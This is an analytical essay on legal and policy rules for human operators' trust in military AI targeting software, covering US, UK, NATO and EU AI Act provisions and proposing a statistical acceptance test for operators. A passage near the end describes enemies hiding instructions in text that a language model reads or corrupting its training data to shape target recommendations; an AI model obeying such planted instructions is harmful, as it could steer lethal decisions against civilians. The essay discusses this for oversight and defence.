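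The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Both reactions are understandable, because states now have a text to work from, but no new treaty will require them to follow its provisions on operators before the end of 2028, and there may not be one after that.

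### The American directive

National policies can bind armed forces sooner. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described this standard as flexible, with no fixed level for every weapon and situation, and say it does not require manual control of the weapon.

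The directive is more specific about interfaces, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such feedback might have helped the Patriot director who ordered launchers to be made ready without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Commanders and operators must also have training and doctrine that help them understand the weapon's functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. These requirements are a sensible basis for appropriate trust, but a weapon could pass the tests even if its crew followed most of its wrong recommendations, unless the testers chose to measure how often this happened.

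The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so it is mainly a safeguard against firing at the wrong thing. A crew that understood its weapon's capabilities would be less likely to distrust it without reason, but the directive puts less emphasis on threats missed because of under-trust.

The directive also leaves a gap for decision-support systems, though a narrower one than in Geneva. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that find or prioritise possible targets for an operator to choose from, but not systems that are not weapons. It therefore covers a missile launcher that ranks targets on its own display, but appears not to cover separate software such as Maven, even if the same officer accepts both lists in the same way.

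The ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 partly fill this gap. They apply to all its AI, and one calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. But none is as concrete as the directive's rules on interfaces.

The directive is an internal order, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of changes within 30 days. Lawmakers would therefore learn if the department removed a safeguard for operators, but they would have to pass a law to restore it.

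### Britain and NATO

Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, so it applies to targeting software that the American directive leaves out. It implements five ethical principles from 2022. Under the principle of understanding, relevant people "must" appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must include ways to make this possible.

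Because this principle refers to outputs, it comes unusually close to the idea of appropriate trust. It implies that general knowledge of her software should not be enough for an analyst who has to act on a particular label. The principle could also apply to under-trust, since an analyst who rejects a well-supported label because she has misread the evidence does not understand the output either.

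However, the word "appropriately" gives the officials who apply the policy a lot of discretion. They could set analysts a demanding test using outputs known to be right or wrong, or they could accept a signed form confirming that the analyst had attended a course. JSP 936 is binding as internal policy, but it doesn't give a civilian harmed by an attack any new right to sue on the grounds that an operator misunderstood the software.

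NATO's principles, adopted by its members in 2021, also cover AI in general. They call for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", and for steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data. The second commitment concerns the software and its data, so it would not deal with an operator who accepts a wrong label from software trained on good data.

The NATO principle on understanding, like the Geneva wording of September 2026, concerns whether people can understand the system, whereas the British principle concerns whether they actually do. An inspector could check much of the NATO principle by examining the software, its documentation and its interface, but to check the British one she would also have to test the analysts.

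## Whether appropriate trust can be made a legal requirement

A rule on operators' trust could require at least five things: awareness of automation bias, training, particular design features, proof that typical operators make few mistakes with the system, or monitoring once the system is in use. These duties bind different people, and some are much easier to enforce than others.

| Duty | Whom it binds | What would prove a breach | How to evade it |
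|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | The supplier, the armed force or both | Operators never received a warning | Put a warning in the manual |
| Training | The armed force | Missing course records, or operators who fail an exam | Hold a short course with an easy exam |
| Design features | The supplier and the officials who buy the system | An inspection finds the feature missing | Install a feature that operators have no time to use |
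| Tested limit on both kinds of error | The armed force and the official who approves the system | No valid test, or use outside the tested conditions | Plant easy errors, pick the best operators, or repeat the test until they pass |
| Monitoring in use | The supplier, the armed force and its commanders | Missing logs, or no response to a bad pattern | Record approvals but never check what the targets were |

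### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, already mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The Act covers "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires providers (the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market) to enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of this possible tendency. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

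The Act does not cover weapons. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law governs defence policy. A defence ministry could still copy Article 14 into its own rules, so the article's weaknesses matter here. No court has tested Article 14, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

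Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They mainly object that it binds too few of the people who cause the problem. It addresses providers, but automation bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), where tiredness, workload, training and colleagues all affect it. A provider controls the screen and the manual but can't stop a manager from doubling the caseload. In a targeting cell, a copy of Article 14 would make the software company responsible for a warning but would not cover the commander who orders 30 approvals an hour.

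A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this article, read together with Article 14, also obliges deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes. That reading is plausible, but a ministry writing its own rule could name the commander explicitly.

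The Act also neglects design. A system does not count as high-risk merely because its design encourages over-reliance. A duty of awareness does not cover some of the best measures, such as a lighter workload, because they reduce bias without making anyone more aware of it. Providers may also decide for themselves that certain systems are not high-risk, for example because the systems are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. That review offers little protection if reviewers tend to defer to the machine. A defence ministry would make the same mistake if it exempted targeting software because an officer approves every strike.

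Enforcement is the hardest part. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the duty just by printing a paragraph about automation bias in the instructions, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a warning was effective without checking. But a single bad decision rarely proves bias, since a careful person could make the same one. Re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. In the Lavender case, such an expert could have said a good deal about the 20-second approvals, but not whether over-trust or orders explained them.

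They also warn that a provider who fears a fine for automation bias can overcorrect, protecting itself by encouraging users to doubt everything. The deployer and the people affected then bear the consequences when users reject correct output. Lawmakers may have accepted this because they prefer human errors to giving machines more power over decisions. That preference is harder to defend for an air-defence crew, because both too much doubt and too much trust can kill people.

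### Training, design and monitoring in the same Act

In July 2026 the EU weakened its general requirement to train people who work with AI. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Spanish agency AESIA had already concluded, in guidance on the old wording, that there was no obligation to measure what employees knew.

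An organisation can easily satisfy a duty of this kind without showing much about its staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. An armed force could also require staff to pass an exam in spotting the software's mistakes, which would not be strange, since armies already make soldiers pass shooting tests. To evade this requirement, a trainer would have to set an easy exam, and an inspector could check for that by reading the questions.

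Design duties are simpler to check. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for police and border control. Suppose each of two targeting officers follows 20 percent of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will follow the same wrong recommendation only 4 percent of the time. If both look at the same blurred image, the figure could be close to 20 percent. A rule for weapons should therefore require the second officer to have a different source of information as well as a separate login. Article 14 also mentions a stop button, but an operator could not use one to stop a drone that has no radio link.

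The Act divides monitoring between providers and deployers. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines providers' monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their systems to see whether anything needs correcting. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and, where relevant, inform its provider. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The duty to suspend is stronger than anything in the military texts on operators' trust, because it requires someone to act on what the monitoring reveals. The six-month minimum for logs is too short for war. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab strike almost nine months afterwards, and a force that kept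 its logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted them by then.

### Checklists and tests

An inspector can check compliance by using a checklist or by observing what overseers do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two methods in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might ask whether someone told the overseer about over-trust, whether she had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. It costs little, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad output and override it correctly. This measures what the law is meant to ensure, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not hold in other settings.

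Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because after a failure its designers can always say it was the best available. They worry about the burden on small businesses, but this concern matters less for an armed force, which has simulators, trained operators and the authority to order them to take part in tests.

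A draft European standard on human oversight has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The draft is listed in the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. Public comment on it closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

### A sample clause

A performance rule for software that recommends targets might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

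1. No unit may act on the system's recommendations unless the current version has passed a test. An independent tester draws the operators by lot from the units that will use it.
2. Each operator in the test handles 12 recommendations an hour, with the screens, sources and staffing of ordinary duty.
3. The version passes only if the results show, with 95 percent confidence for each limit, that such operators approve fewer than 5 percent of wrong recommendations and reject fewer than 15 percent of right ones.
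4. A recommendation is wrong if the target is not a military objective, or if the estimate of civilian harm leaves out people or buildings nearby.
5. No commander may exceed the tested pace, except against an imminent attack.
6. A pass does not make any attack lawful, and operators must still make every feasible check.

This clause binds the armed force, the official who certifies the result and the commander who sets the pace. They would breach it by using an untested version of the software or by demanding 30 decisions an hour from an operator who passed the test at 12. A prosecutor or inspector could establish either breach from the logs, without having to prove what anyone felt about the software. An operator does not breach the clause by following one wrong recommendation.

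The second limit stops a force from passing by making operators suspicious of everything. Operators could also avoid mistakes by postponing every decision, so the tester should count any recommendation still undecided at the end of the shift as rejected.

Item 4 covers omissions, such as a clinic missing from the damage estimate, and errors that operators cannot find. If the only source on their screens is an official database with an old entry for a school, they will fail however careful they are. The force must then give them a recent photograph or keep the system out of use, which is the right result.

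The clause does not test proportionality, because there is no set of correct answers for whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Testers can establish whether a clinic stood beside a target, but they cannot score a lawyer's judgement about the strike. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a similar problem in hiring. A provider might treat selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of another's. If a company invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the ratio is 75 percent, but the company may still judge the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's figure.

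### The acceptance test

By the formula used earlier for a 1 percent limit, approving none of 59 planted errors would be enough to show that a group approves fewer than 5 percent of wrong recommendations. But this test is unfair to good operators, because a group whose true rate is 2 percent would fail it about 70 percent of the time.

A longer test can allow some mistakes. With 311 planted errors and at most nine approvals, a group with a true rate of 5 percent would pass about one time in 20, and a group at 2 percent about nine times in ten. A group at 3 percent, which is within the limit, would still fail nearly half the time. The armed force would therefore have to aim well below the limit.

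This calculation treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Suppose each operator sees eight planted errors and the correlation between her answers is 0.1. The test then needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many errors, or about 529. That takes 67 operators, who would see 536 errors in total and could approve roughly 15 of them and still pass.

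If the software is wrong about 4 percent of the time, testers can mix each operator's eight errors with 184 right recommendations and keep the error rate realistic. At 12 recommendations an hour, each operator needs two eight-hour shifts. The whole test takes 134 shifts, which is expensive, but an armed force buying a major targeting system could afford it. Checking the limit on rejecting right recommendations requires no extra shifts, because the operators already see more than 12,000 of them.

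A group average can hide a dangerous individual, since two operators could account for all 15 approvals. The force could retrain any operator who approves two or more of the eight errors in her test. This rule would retrain an operator whose true approval rate for errors is 2 percent about one time in 100, and one whose rate is 25 percent about 63 percent of the time. It would therefore miss more than a third of operators with the higher rate, and only further testing would find them.

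The people who run the test can also cheat. If they choose the errors themselves, they can pick obvious ones, so the independent tester should draw the errors from mistakes the software has made in trials and operations and give different operators different errors. Those running the test could also repeat it until a group passes. A group exactly at the 5 percent limit has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the tester must register every attempt in advance and count the failures.

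### Retesting after an update

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether new software or new staff should trigger one. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If this definition were applied to targeting software, a supplier could easily avoid it by listing many future changes in the first assessment or by dividing a large change into small ones.

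A rule based on behaviour would be harder to avoid. The tester could keep 5,000 recorded cases secret from the supplier, run each new version on them and order a full retest if more than 50 of its recommendations differ from those of the last tested version. If each version were compared only with the previous update, ten updates that each changed 49 recommendations could alter nearly 500 without a test. The tester should also order a retest after any new type of error in cases that operators normally accept without checking, a new screen layout, or the arrival of many new operators.

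Frequent updates would make this unworkable, since most units could not manage 134 shifts a week. The force would probably install ordinary updates once or twice a year. It could allow an urgent repair for 30 days at half the tested pace, with a second officer using a separate source. It could also forbid renewal so that the emergency measure does not become permanent.

More accurate software takes longer to test. If the error rate falls from 4 to 1 percent, an operator must see 800 recommendations to encounter eight errors at a realistic rate, which takes more than eight shifts instead of two. Testers could give more operators fewer errors each, but they would learn less about any one operator. The longer test would be hard to avoid, because operators are likely to check recommendations less once they get used to a more accurate system.

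### Objections to a performance limit

A government cannot order an officer to hold an attitude. Courts do infer mental states such as intent from evidence, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, but it would be odd to prosecute someone over whether their trust was appropriate. The sample clause avoids this problem by regulating reliance. An operator may privately like or dislike the software as long as she rejects its errors and accepts its correct output, just as a driver may disagree with a speed limit she obeys. The drawback is that a bad result does not show whether over-trust, poor sources or haste caused it, though the force has to fix the problem in any case.

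Context is a more serious difficulty. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no single score can describe even a rifle, which jams more often in a desert than in a forest and less often in the hands of a marine who keeps it clean. The paper argues that reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user. This is a good argument against a universal score, but it supports a test that states the task, the users and the conditions. McFarland similarly describes trust as relying on a system to do a specified thing in specified circumstances, as if under a contract. A force that wants to use the software at night or under jamming can test those conditions too. Testing four sets of conditions would take 536 shifts, and the force could not use the software in conditions it had not tested.

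The acceptable limit also depends on how much harm each mistake does. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes a method adapted from climate policy. Regulators would estimate a risk from the likelihood and severity of harm, consider how strong the evidence is, and set a threshold based on how much risk the community will accept. Over-reliance and insufficient training are among the factors that raise the risk. A ship's missile defence and a cell that plans strikes on houses could have very different limits under this method.

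Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum of many interested parties to set the thresholds, but admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when a weapon crosses borders. A national parliament could set limits for its own forces, but the civilians most likely to die from a wrong recommendation usually live in another country and cannot vote for that parliament.

Secrecy would weaken any duty that relies on test results. An armed force has good reason to hide which errors its operators miss, because an enemy could reproduce them. It has much less reason to hide how many operators took part, how fast they worked, or whether an independent tester signed the certificate. A parliamentary committee and inspectors with security clearance could see the results that are kept secret. Foreign governments would still have to accept the results largely without checking them.

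In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Conradie (2026) conclude that Western limits are strategically defensible only with commitments that other countries can verify. Otherwise, they argue, one side bears the burden without achieving the humanitarian benefit. Their conclusion seems too strong for a test of operators. A force that finds out which wrong targets its officers approve can waste fewer missiles, whatever its enemy does. The argument applies better to the limit on pace, which could be a disadvantage in a fast war.

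Enemies will create conditions that the tests did not cover. Küsters and Conradie describe how an opponent could hide instructions in text that a language model reads, corrupt its training data or feed its sensors false signals. The officer would then approve a plausible recommendation that the enemy had shaped. Testers can have a team invent such tricks and include them among the planted errors. They can also give the certificate an expiry date and require the force to suspend or slow the system when its logs show an unexpected change. These measures do not protect the first unit to meet a deception that nobody thought of, so a certificate, which is evidence about past conditions, cannot guarantee what will happen in the next battle.

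The last objection is the moral one that a government that lets operators approve up to 5 percent of wrong recommendations may seem to have authorised the wrongful strikes that result. If a unit receives 1,000 recommendations a week and 40 are wrong, operators exactly at the limit would approve two of the wrong ones a week, or about 100 a year. Commanders may also stop trying to improve once they have met the limit, and officers could come to treat it as permission to proceed, as they sometimes treat a casualty cut-off value.

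Item 6 is a partial answer, because passing the test would not excuse an attack in which a further check was feasible. Another comes from British safety regulation, which Blanchard and colleagues mention for its principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Used this way, the limit would mark where a system becomes unacceptable, and a force below it would still have to reduce errors where it reasonably could. Lawmakers could also choose a stricter figure. A limit of 1 percent would cut wrongful approvals to about 20 a year, but the test would need about five times as many planted errors. Without any limit, wrongful approvals would still happen, and their number would be unknown. The sources who described Lavender said that officers went on approving its lists while believing that about one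 name in ten was wrong.

### Limits and bans before trust

Some people would regulate the weapon first because they doubt that anyone can make operators' trust reliable. The mixed results of training, explanations and enforced pauses give them good reason for doubt. A limit on targets, area or duration works the same whether the operator is alert, exhausted or too trusting of the machine. Also, once a drone without a radio link has been launched, the operator can no longer intervene, so a rule about reliance can't correct mistakes after that point.

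In its 2021 position, which Blanchard and colleagues quote, the ICRC goes further and recommends a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. On this view, it makes no sense to measure trust in a weapon that nobody could have good grounds to trust. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban still needs a threshold and a way to test for it. This makes the ban harder to draft but does not refute it, since a weapon far beyond any sensible threshold would be easy to identify.

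Supporters of limits can also value operators' understanding. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks in March, describes users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. The campaign wants a binding treaty to include that understanding alongside other controls.

Limits on the number of engagements and limits on location have different effects. On the road described earlier, where only 49 percent of "hostile" labels were right, a cap of ten engagements would reduce the expected number of harmless objects attacked from 98 to about five. But about half of the attacks would still be wrong, and the cap would not make them lawful. Moving the weapon to the trench line from the same example would make nearly all its labels right. The commander would still have to use her judgement, but she would do so before launch,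 when deciding whether to trust her information about who is in the trench.

For an autonomous weapon, limits should therefore come first, and a performance test should cover how well commanders choose them. For decision-support software, the order is less obvious. An area limit does little for an officer who approves names from a list, and a ban on unpredictable weapons may not cover her software. She needs time and a second source. Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone acts on a recommendation, and argue that urgency did not prevent review in the Gaza and Minab cases. They also want treaties to focus on systems for which nobody can reconstruct afterwards how data led to an attack, because no one could verify compliance with any other duty for those systems.

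### Whether existing law is enough

Others think the existing duties to verify targets and review new weapons are enough, and Russia opposed new restrictions in Geneva on similar grounds. Critics sometimes underestimate this position. A duty to take feasible precautions can be applied to new sensors and new kinds of deception without amendment, while a figure fixed in law may become too lax or too strict within a year. National testers know the weapon, the crews and the enemy, and can use secret data they would never show an international inspector.

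*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* supports part of this argument, though it does not claim that present testing is good enough. It rejects blanket conclusions about autonomous weapons because competent users can work around a system's weaknesses. On this view, if an anti-radiation missile hits a civilian transmitter, whoever fired it in the wrong place is at fault. Training and command responsibility therefore matter more than a general limit on the technology.

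However, if an argument relies on competent users, it is important to test them. McFarland finds almost nothing in existing law about the relationship that must exist between people and the weapons they operate. A state can review a targeting system, test the software thoroughly and never measure how often its officers approve the software's mistakes. It may still have complied with Article 36 as it understands it, and nobody outside the ministry would know that the measurement was missing. Governments that consider national testing sufficient could make their case much stronger, without revealing any weakness, by publishing how many operators took part in each review and how many decisions an hour they had to make.
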